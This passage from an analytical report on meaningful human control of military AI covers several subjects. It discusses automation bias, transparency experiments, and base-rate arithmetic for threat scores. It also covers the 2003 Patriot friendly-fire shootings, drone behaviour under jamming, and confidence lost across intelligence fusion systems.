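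| Per 100 vehicles | Clear weather | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels from the system | 95 | 60 |
| Correct labels the operator expects | 95 | 95 |
| Errors if the operator accepts every label | 5 | 40 |
| Errors if the operator judges every vehicle alone | 15 | 25 |

Suppose 800 of every 1,000 vehicles arrive in clear weather and 200 in dust. An operator who accepts the system's labels in clear weather and ignores them in dust makes 90 errors. Accepting every label produces 120 errors, which makes the system right 88% of the time, and judging every vehicle alone produces 170. If the operator compares only those last two totals, deferring to the system every time seems best.

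The 88% figure doesn't help the operator find that policy, because someone who believes it will trust the system slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in dust, where two thirds of its errors occur. The operator needs to know when the system is unreliable. An operator can see dust, but a new kind of camouflage net might cause as many errors without anyone noticing a change.

### Showing the operator what the agent is doing

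One way to help operators is to make the system's workings visible. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency* model, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, a display shows the agent's current actions and goals. The second level adds the agent's reasoning, and the third adds its predicted outcomes and how uncertain they are.

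On the warship, the first level might be a line on the screen showing that the software is tracking the fast boat. The second would add that it ranks this boat first because the boat is heading for the ship and hasn't answered the radio. The third would add estimates that the boat will arrive in 90 seconds and has a 70% chance of being hostile. The officer can then compare these reasons with what they already know. If the ship's own radio has been faulty all morning, the lack of an answer is very weak evidence that the boat is hostile.

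Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model on a task in which participants directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. The first plan was wrong in three missions out of eight, because the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as what the commander wanted. A good operator would accept the first plan when it was right (*correct use*) and reject it when it was wrong (*correct rejection*). Every participant worked with all three levels of transparency. They performed better as the level rose, with no increase in workload or response time. They also trusted the agent more, but their better choices are the stronger result, because a display that only raised trust would have led people to accept the bad plans too.

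More explanation didn't always help. In two related experiments, participants chose convoy routes with advice from an agent. Complacent acceptance of its advice rose again when its explanation included ambiguous details. Participants with more information about their surroundings rejected more of the agent's recommendations, however much of its reasoning they could see. This suggests that a separate source of information can matter more than a fuller explanation from the agent, because an agent that misreads the situation will base its explanation on the same mistake.

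Recent results from US Army aviators were less favourable to transparency. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) gave 24 aviators simultaneous computer tasks that imitate the demands of flying. Automation could take over a task when a model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high. Sessions differed in whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and in whether the aviator chose whether to hand over the task or the automation took it. Each aviator tried all four combinations.

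The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system and understanding the situation. It didn't significantly increase their trust. Control over handing tasks to the automation mattered more for trust. Aviators who had that control matched their reliance to the automation better and spent less time watching tasks they had handed over. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasons by default and letting pilots call them up.

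The two results don't necessarily conflict. Mercado's participants had to choose between two plans, and the extra information was about that choice. The aviators were already doing several things at once, so the explanation gave them one more thing to read. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency was generally beneficial, though its effects varied by task and by how well designers had built the information into the main display. Transparency looked most promising where people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. A designer can reasonably expect reasons to help an officer decide whether a boat is hostile, but has less cause to expect a continuous explanation of the ship's steering to help.

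### The chatty co-pilot

A panel at the HFM-322 workshop in Berlin preferred a "chatty co-pilot" to a "silent autopilot". A silent autopilot works without reporting what it is doing until it meets a problem it can't handle, then hands that problem to an operator who hasn't been following. A chatty co-pilot reports its actions and any potential problems as it works, so the operator has some idea of the situation before having to act.

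The panel also recognised that this talk takes up the officer's attention. If the software on the warship spends six seconds describing each of 40 boats, one round takes four minutes, and the fast boat arrives in 90 seconds. The officer will probably stop listening well before then. A useful co-pilot would have to be quiet about the 37 boats that are behaving as expected, so the software decides which boats to mention. If it wrongly classifies a boat as ordinary, the officer hears nothing about it and may make an error of omission.

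The panel also proposed an alarm to warn operators when they are losing control. It would concern the relationship between the person and the machine, whereas most alarms concern the machine or the enemy. On the warship, for example, it might go off if the officer has approved ten labels in a row in under two seconds each, or if a boat will arrive before anyone could finish judging it.

This would help because people who are losing track of a situation often don't notice. But the software can measure how long an officer looked at a boat much more easily than whether the officer understood what they saw. Officers may also come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that they are in control, which would itself be automation bias. An officer who is already behind can't do much with a warning, so it is more useful if it also goes to a captain who can slow the ship or call another officer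 to the console.

### Trust as a relationship

These proposals mostly assume that an operator with the right information at the right moment will rely on the system appropriately. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for the HFM-377 symposium, Chiou and Lee argue that this is too narrow. They agree that people need good information, but point out that in complex work the person and the machine will always know different things, and that someone often has to make a hard decision however well the two have communicated. Too much information can also tire people until they leave the work to the machine and no longer feel responsible for it.

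Chiou and Lee treat trust as a relation that changes as two parties respond to each other. On this view, researchers should study the person and the machine as a pair, since measuring each separately would miss how they adjust to each other. Suppose an officer corrects the software's label for a fishing boat. If the software then labels the next identical boat as hostile, the officer learns that corrections have no effect and may stop making them. If it revises the label and prompts the officer to check two similar boats, the officer has a reason to keep correcting it. The software's accuracy up to that point could be the same in both cases.

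The quality they want from a machine is *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate and give useful responses in varied situations. With support from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, they are turning it into a rating scale with five criteria:

- **Ability.** The machine has the information, time and equipment for its task, and tells the person promptly when it doesn't.
- **Human-centred.** It anticipates the person's needs and notices when they have missed something.
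- **Collaboration.** The division of work is clear, and the machine takes the initiative when that suits the situation.
- **Contextualisation.** It keeps track of changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- **Prioritisation.** It puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the individual operator's when they conflict.

The last criterion is hard to fit into an account of control. An officer may hold fire because something looks wrong, while the software recommends firing because the captain's goal is to protect the ship. A system that always followed the captain's goals could be very responsive and still make it harder for the officer to refuse. The criterion would need an exception for the operator's right to stop the system.

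The scale is also at an early stage. Chiou and Lee's team had only planned a study with participants when they wrote the paper. They drew up 15 items from their own expertise, grouped them into the five criteria and then searched the literature for support. They selected 315 of 2,981 articles for full review and report substantial support and no gaps. Since they searched for terms taken from the criteria, such as "adaptability" together with "trust", they were more likely to find support for their own list than to find a quality missing from it.

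Even so, the aviators' results fit the relational view quite well. Being able to accept or refuse each handover helped them calibrate their trust more than a display of the automation's reasons did. But the experiment lasted only four sessions, so it couldn't show how trust develops over months at sea.

### Do soldiers defer to machines?

Much legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes that operators will approve whatever the software recommends. Until recently, few studies had tested this with military personnel. Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey experiment, for example, used 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with almost no experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it.

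In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the civilians who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time, at random.

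In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice from the algorithm, compared with 18.2% for civilians. These estimates account for differences such as sex and AI background. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets also got 77% of answers right during practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap in following wrong advice.

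Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. That figure probably greatly overstates distrust. Only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

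*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a much larger pair of experiments, which used a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, quoted in full in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the main results of this work, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

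This counts against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendations to a person's. It doesn't show that they trusted the software too little, because a lower approval rate is a mistake only if the recommendations deserved more approval. For the same reason, closing the gap with more detail isn't necessarily an improvement. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

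*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 officer cadets in Australia with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, each about 20 seconds long, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The cadets had little reason to read the labels because, unlike an officer looking at a dot on a radar screen, they could see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera.

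These experiments make blind deference seem less likely when people can judge the evidence themselves and know the stakes are high. They don't reproduce conditions such as the fifth hour of a watch or pressure from a commander who wants more targets. In the West Point study, at least, participants also had no chance to make errors of omission, that is, to miss something because an alarm stayed silent.

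### Advisers that can argue

None of these military experiments used a language model that could discuss its advice, and the evidence on such advisers is mostly civilian. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

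Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Those given the model's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had been trained, but the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without the training, because all of them had it.

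The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 good answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

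### Which remedies help?

**Confidence displays** address the problem of dust, provided that the displayed confidence changes with the situation. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls and more often changed their response when the aid was wrong.

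A general claim about quality is much less useful. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds with the first kind and 4.6% with the second, while civilians treated the two almost the same. The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But both kinds of adviser were right equally often in this experiment, so the cadets were responding to a label that was unrelated to accuracy. Testing is a reason for confidence in real procurement, but a manufacturer could exploit the habit of trusting such a label.

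**Explanations** have had mixed results. They helped people choose between an agent's plans, but they added to the aviators' workload, and the medical staff in the earlier triage experiment hardly used them. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A short reason that the officer can check against the video is probably more useful than a long one they can't check.

**Forced prior judgement** requires people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first. They found that these methods reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. The West Point experiment can't add to this evidence, because everyone in it answered first. The method also takes time. If an officer needs 60 seconds to judge a boat, the method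 suits deciding whether one boat is hostile, but not the first sorting of forty.

**Training on failures** lets operators see the system go wrong before a failure has real consequences. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though still not completely.

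Instructors can't leave these failures to chance, because if a system is right 95% of the time, a crew that practises with 20 boats has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors. But if instructors plant errors at random in half the cases, the crew will learn to distrust good advice. It would be better to reproduce the conditions in which the system really fails. The operator at the desert base would then see most of the errors in dust and learn to check the weather before accepting a label.

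## What happens to control at machine speed?

A lookout who has learned when a label is likely to be wrong still needs time to use that knowledge. In a base-defence scenario from the HFM-322 workshop in Berlin (Annex B.2), the lookout takes three seconds.

### A courier at the gate

A system guarding a military base scores each approaching vehicle on how likely it is to be hostile. Above 70%, the system engages without human confirmation. Between 5% and 70%, it requires confirmation from a human lookout. The base has already suffered one deadly attack, and the system has had one success. Then a vehicle scores 61%. The lookout confirms in three seconds, and the system kills a courier.

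The lookout was in the loop, and a log would record that a person approved the shot, but other people had already determined most of what happened. The lookout had to approve an attack on this vehicle only because someone had set the upper threshold at 70%. If the threshold had been 60%, the system would have killed the courier without the lookout's approval. Developers had chosen the data used to train the system to recognize hostile vehicles, and designers had chosen to express the result as a single percentage.

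A real base would require more such decisions. Someone would have to choose how far from the gate the system prompts the lookout, and whether the lookout can respond with a warning or a barrier instead of a shot. They would also have to decide whether to give the system a list of expected deliveries, and a courier on that list might never have scored 61%.

Anyone who remembers the two earlier events has learned that hesitation can cost lives and that the system can be right, which are both reasons to confirm quickly. But two events are almost no evidence of how often the system is right. A system that is wrong half the time has an even chance of getting its first case right. After the attack, a commander could have reviewed the thresholds and told the lookouts what a score of 61% meant. If nobody did, the lookouts had to work it out from experience.

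### Three seconds

The lookout has to do four things in those three seconds. The times below are an invented but fairly generous split.

| Step | What the lookout has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See the question and find the vehicle | 0.8 s |
| Understanding | Work out what the vehicle is doing and what the score means | 1.2 s |
| Deciding | Weigh a possible attack against a possible mistake | 0.6 s |
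| Acting | Press the button | 0.4 s |

Measured response times suggest that a person can notice something and act within three seconds, but probably can't also understand what they are seeing. The engineer Missy Cummings, co-author of the simulator study with four aircraft, puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention. Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies found that drivers respond in about 0.7 seconds when they expect to brake and about 1.5 seconds when surprised. But a driver who sees brake lights already knows what they mean and what to do, while the lookout has to find out whether a stranger is an attacker.

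People need much longer to take over from a machine they have only been watching. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. For comparison, the West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds just to judge the shape of one aircraft. Freedburg (2017) blamed deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets on the switch from monitoring a computer to directing it.

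A designer can turn this into a *decision-time budget* by working out how long a person needs to decide and having the system prompt them early enough. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds. If trials showed that a lookout needs 20 seconds, the system would have to prompt them when the vehicle was still 280 metres away. Concrete blocks that slow drivers to 15 km/h would cut that distance to about 83 metres. The blocks are a form of indirect control, and they may help the courier more than a better screen would.

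### What a score of 61% hides

More time wouldn't have helped much if the lookout took 61% to mean that the vehicle was probably hostile. Whether that is correct depends on how common hostile vehicles are at this gate.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the vehicles in the network's training data were hostile, but only 1 in 1,000 is hostile at the gate. Suppose also that the scores were accurate for the training data, and that each type of vehicle, hostile or harmless, looks the same at the gate as it did in that data.

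Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times as often vehicles that look like this one occur among hostile vehicles as among harmless ones. The training data had equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles, so a score of 0.61 gives a strength of 0.61 / 0.39, or only about 1.56.

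At the gate, the odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying by 1.56 gives odds of about 0.00157, which is a probability of about 0.16%. The same calculation works for other scores:

| Score | Strength of the evidence | Chance that the vehicle is hostile | Hostile vehicles with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.56 | 0.16% | 1 in 640 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.23% | 1 in 430 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |
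| 99% | 99 | 9% | 1 in 11 |

On these assumptions, the automatic threshold is even more alarming than the lookout's mistake. The system fires by itself at vehicles that score just over 70%, and about 429 of every 430 such vehicles are harmless. Even among vehicles that score 99%, ten out of eleven would be harmless.

A recent attack is a reason to expect more attackers, but even if 1 vehicle in 100 were hostile, a score of 61% would mean only about a 1.6% chance that the vehicle is hostile. If 1 in 10 were, the chance would be about 15%. The lookout could also add evidence, such as a driver speeding up after a warning. If 1 vehicle in 1,000 were hostile, that behaviour would have to be about 640 times as common among attackers as among harmless drivers to bring the chance to 50%, even with the score taken into account. A glance of a second or two is unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

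Engineers can correct the scores if they have a rough estimate of how common hostile vehicles are where the system will work. That estimate is therefore one of the system's most important settings, and someone has to be responsible for updating it. An officer who moves the system from a front-line checkpoint to a quiet supply base changes what every score means, even though the software stays the same.

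### Is there any control at the tactical level?

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, claims that people have no meaningful control at the tactical level, where crews deal with individual targets. The courier's death looks like a good example. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) sets out her argument that time pressure, stress and incomplete information make errors so likely that adding a person at the last moment gives very little control. In her view, the most meaningful control is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

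In one of her cases, from northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, American F-15 fighters mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an airborne radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters didn't know. People were in the loop throughout, but none of them prevented the attack, and one government investigation counted 130 human errors.

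Cummings argues differently about fixed targets. Planners may spend weeks choosing a building, senior officials and lawyers approve it, and the pilot mostly has to fly the bomb to the right point. A Tomahawk cruise missile can do that from more than 1,000 miles away, without a pilot's fatigue or fear. No one can control it in real time after launch, but she sees little loss in that because people have already made the important decision.

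In 2019 she thought computer vision was far too unreliable for armed forces to remove people from fast-moving engagements, and wanted people to keep identifying moving targets until machines proved significantly better at it. Vision software has improved since, but her requirement for proof still applies. She proposes "meaningful human certification" in two layers. A responsible person certifies that the target is legitimate, and the weapon must be certified through rigorous testing to recognise and engage it better than people would. She would also end the American practice of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

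Her claim is convincing for the lookout with three seconds but too broad for the tactical level as a whole. Someone on the radar plane had the information that could have saved the people in the helicopters, and a better exchange between two controllers might have been enough. The half-second lag didn't cause their deaths. The time available also varies greatly between tactical engagements.

Another of Cummings's cases shows that planning ahead can fail too. In May 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake. Cummings replies that accountability was at least clear, which matters afterwards but didn't give anyone control over where the bombs fell.

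### Limits, modes and abort rules

The NATO groups accept much of this but reply that control set in advance can take over where real-time control stops. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* lists limits on time, area and behaviour, preset responses to specific situations, and criteria for disabling a system or aborting its mission. Commanders choose these measures according to how quickly the situation is changing and who else is present.

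NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the summary of the 2024 symposium in Amsterdam, warns that human factors may become "the first victim of speed (again)". It points out that technology changes much faster than people and societies adapt.

Point defence, the last defence of a ship or base against incoming missiles, is the case that best supports the groups' reply. Suppose a ship's gun can hit a missile within two kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in under seven seconds, and one at 900 metres per second in just over two. No officer could examine each target in that time, but the captain can decide when to switch the gun to automatic, in which directions it may fire and how fast an object must approach for the gun to treat it as a missile.

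These limits work because few harmless objects fly low over open sea towards a warship at 300 metres per second. The evidence is very strong and innocent objects are rare, whereas at the gate the evidence was weak and almost everyone was innocent. The decision could be equally fast in both places, so we can't judge from speed alone whether prior control is good enough.

An automatic mode can still go wrong when circumstances change. During an exercise in June 1996, a Japanese destroyer's automatic gun shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members survived. The airspace the gun covers normally contains no innocent aircraft, but this time one was flying ahead of the target. An automatic mode is therefore safest if it lapses after a set time, so that someone has to decide again whether the conditions for using it still hold.

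### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can engage aircraft and missiles with varying amounts of human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The pilot and navigator died.

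Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that a Royal Air Force inquiry had found several contributing causes. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were wide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, given what was known about the Iraqi threat. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that did so.

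FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was also working in autonomous mode because of a problem with its communications suite. "Autonomous" here means cut off from the normal command network, not that software was acting alone. The crew had to decide without the wider view of the airspace that a headquarters could have given them.

American investigators found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement when it fired. The two inquiries are more compatible than they first appear. The instructions need examining if a crew can follow them correctly and still kill two allies.

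The crew also had about a minute to respond, much longer than an engagement at machine speed would allow. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also noted that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if this crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. This counts against Cummings's broadest claim, because some control was available at the tactical level, though doctrine and training discouraged the crew from using it. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, so the better remedy was to narrow the criteria before the war.

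The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April, and its pilot, Nathan White, died. Paul Scharre describes the events in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and the battery received an order to bring its launchers to "ready". The crew hadn't meant to fire yet, but the system was in an automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved hadn't realised that, in this mode, the decision to ready the launchers was also the decision to shoot.

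The arithmetic of the gate also applies to air defence. In 2005 the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the invasion and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had wrongly labelled one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false, even though it had classified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly.

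Ding (2024) examines four cases, including the Patriot shootings and the performance of software in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. In each, earlier choices about software development by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the risk of accidents. Drawing on more than 35 years of work with Army air defence, Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that crews need more training as automation takes over routine tasks, because only the difficult judgements are left to them.

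The NATO groups are right that control over a fast system lies mostly with the people who configure it beforehand. Those who set Patriot's criteria, rules and modes had far more influence over what happened to the Tornado than Patriot's crew did in the one minute they had. But the people who configured the system used their influence badly, or perhaps didn't realise they had it. Prior control is meaningful only if someone checks the settings against the conditions where the system will operate, which in Kuwait in 2003 included many friendly aircraft.

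### When a drone loses contact

Jamming can cause the same problem at much lower speeds, because an operator who has plenty of time to intervene still can't do so without a radio link. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) says that communications blackouts and satellite navigation jamming already shape combat in Ukraine. She expects this to intensify as NATO relies more on AI.

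A designer has to choose beforehand what a drone does when its communications link fails. It can abandon the mission, as the unarmed Global Hawk does when it lands itself at an emergency airfield. It can continue towards a target that a person has already chosen. Or it can look for a new target by itself, which requires far more foresight from the people who launch the drone.

In a prominent public example of the second option, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at several Russian airbases in June 2025. The SBU said afterwards that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and set off their warheads automatically on reaching their designated targets. Outsiders can't easily check how much the AI did. If the SBU's account is accurate, the conditions suited prior control unusually well, because parked bombers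 are large, they stay still, and planners can study them for months.

Smaller drones at the front face more varied targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Armed forces will find such an improvement hard to refuse. However, the hit rate doesn't measure how often it is still right to strike the target when the drone reaches it.

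How much the scene can change after the operator's last look depends mainly on how long the drone flies without contact. If the operator selects a lorry from 500 metres away and the link then fails, a drone flying at 100 km/h reaches it in 18 seconds. A bystander could walk up in that time, but what the operator last saw is still fairly good evidence of what is there. A drone that searches a town for ten minutes after losing contact may come across people the operator never saw.

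An abort rule would be the simplest safeguard, but if every drone aborts its attack when it loses its signal, a cheap jammer can protect a whole convoy. A workable compromise might let a drone hit only the object its operator had selected, within perhaps 20 seconds of the last contact, and otherwise send it into a field. Commanders would be under constant pressure to extend that limit, so a tired unit shouldn't be able to change it by itself.

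The operator also needs to know exactly what the drone will do. The European Defence Agency describes a hypothetical operator who is experienced with ordinary attack drones but is using one with AI tracking for only the third time in the field. When the drone loses its signal, she may expect it to drop out of the fight as the old ones did. If it carries on, her decision to launch it was less informed than she thought.

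### How fast systems fail together

Each failure so far has involved one system and the people around it. Fast systems can also trigger each other, even if each follows its own rules exactly.

In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon sellers used software to price the same biology book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, in every round, until one copy cost more than $23 million. A loop like this grows whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than one.

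In a hypothetical clash between two forces with automatic drone defences, one side launches twelve drones for every ten it detects, and the other launches eleven. Each round of responses multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, so ten drones become more than a hundred in nine rounds. If a round takes five seconds, this happens in 45 seconds, and an officer who needs a minute to understand the first alert would find a battle already under way. Neither side's engineers would find a mistake by testing their own system.

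Real weapons have interfered with each other in simpler ways. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. An automatic gun on the nearby American frigate USS Jarrett fired at the cloud, and some of its shots hit the Missouri. In March 2003, between the two Patriot shootings, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that its equipment had identified as a threat. Interference between Patriot radars placed too close together was one suspected cause of the false missile on 2 April.

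The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures of this kind *normal accidents*. He expected them in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and where events follow one another too quickly for people to step in. Kunertova applies the idea to military AI and adds that defenders may struggle to tell such an accident from enemy interference. This confusion could be the most dangerous part, because a commander who mistakes a software fault for an attack has a reason to retaliate.

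Sharing data can make this worse. A fast network can spread one faulty radar's false detection of a missile to the screens of three ships before anyone has time to question it, and an officer may mistake it for three separate reports.

A force can test its own systems together, but it can't test them with the enemy's. Even testing its own becomes much more work as systems are added, since ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, without counting groups of three. A more dependable safeguard is a limit that works whatever the cause of the problem, such as a rule that no battery may launch more than a fixed number of drones in ten minutes unless an officer approves again. This would break the loop in the example however the other side had programmed its systems. But an attacker who learned the limit would know how many drones it takes to exhaust the defence, so a navy would have to keep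 the number secret and accept some risk of setting it too low.

Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on escalation thresholds and delegate command authority in advance for situations with very little time, to avoid both escalation and paralysis. Delegation could put the decision with someone close enough to make it, but it only removes the wait for a superior's permission. A local commander with five seconds still has the same problem as the lookout at the gate, and would need a system that slows down when it encounters something unfamiliar.

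## Does the idea work for intelligence, planning and information warfare?

An officer may have two hours to choose each target from a list and still have little control, because software has already determined what is on the list. *AI Beyond Weapons* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies 18 military tasks in command and control, information management, logistics and training that come before anyone selects or attacks a target. When AI does these tasks, people use its output to make decisions.

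### What the person never sees

A panel at an intergovernmental summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023 discussed how decision support systems differ from autonomous weapons. According to Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished decision-making systems, which can carry their own output through to the use of force even if a person is in the loop, from decision support systems, which need a person to turn their output into action.

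The person may be less in charge than it seems. Suppose a filter shows an intelligence analyst 30 of the 4,000 reports that arrive each day. The analyst can question any of those 30, but can't do anything about an important report among the other 3,970.

Reading a random sample of the rejected reports would help. If 20 of them were important, a sample of 100 would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one. With a new sample every day, the chance would reach about 97% within a week. The analyst would then know that the filter was rejecting important reports, though perhaps too late to use them.

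### From a drone to the targeting cell

In an intelligence scenario from the HFM-322 workshop in Berlin (Annex B.3), a drone's on-board recogniser identifies something on the ground. The identification passes through two fusion systems, which combine reports from different sources, before it reaches the targeting cell, the staff who propose what to attack. The recogniser's confidence value gets lost on the way. The details in the table only illustrate how that could happen.

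| Stage | What it concludes | How often it is right | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser on the drone | The vehicle is a rocket launcher | 90% | "Rocket launcher, 90%" |
| First fusion system | A radar tracked the same vehicle an hour ago | 85% | "Rocket launcher", with its route |
| Second fusion system | The vehicle belongs to the battery that shelled the base yesterday | 80% | "Launcher, enemy battery", with its location |

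The confidence value is lost in the first fusion system. Its engineers set it to accept any identification above 75%, and its outgoing message has a field for the type of vehicle but none for confidence. The second fusion system therefore receives the same message whether the recogniser's confidence was 76% or 99%. Both fusion systems also add uncertainty about the route and the unit but don't pass it on, so the targeting cell sees only a red symbol on a map.

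If all three conclusions have to be right and their errors are independent, the symbol is right 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 61% of the time. The errors may well be related, because one bad image can cause errors at every stage. The symbol would be right 80% of the time if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 55% if they never overlapped. It is therefore never more reliable than the weakest stage, and is usually less reliable.

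Fusion can also make a conclusion more certain, which is its purpose. Suppose a launcher and an ordinary lorry are equally likely beforehand, and one report favours the launcher by 9 to 1. The launcher is then 90% likely. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the drone's report reaches a fusion system by two routes and the system counts it twice, the screen will show 99% when the evidence supports only 90%. To prevent this, the system needs a record of where each piece of evidence came from, not just a confidence field in the message.

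The officer could use that record to decide what to check. If another look at the image raised the recogniser's 90% to 98%, confidence in the whole conclusion would rise only from 61% to 67%. If better evidence about the unit instead raised the 80% to 98%, confidence would rise to 75%.

Intelligence services already expect human analysts to report their doubts. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%, so an analyst who reached the same conclusion by hand would have to write that the vehicle was likely the battery's launcher. Fusion software could meet the same standard.

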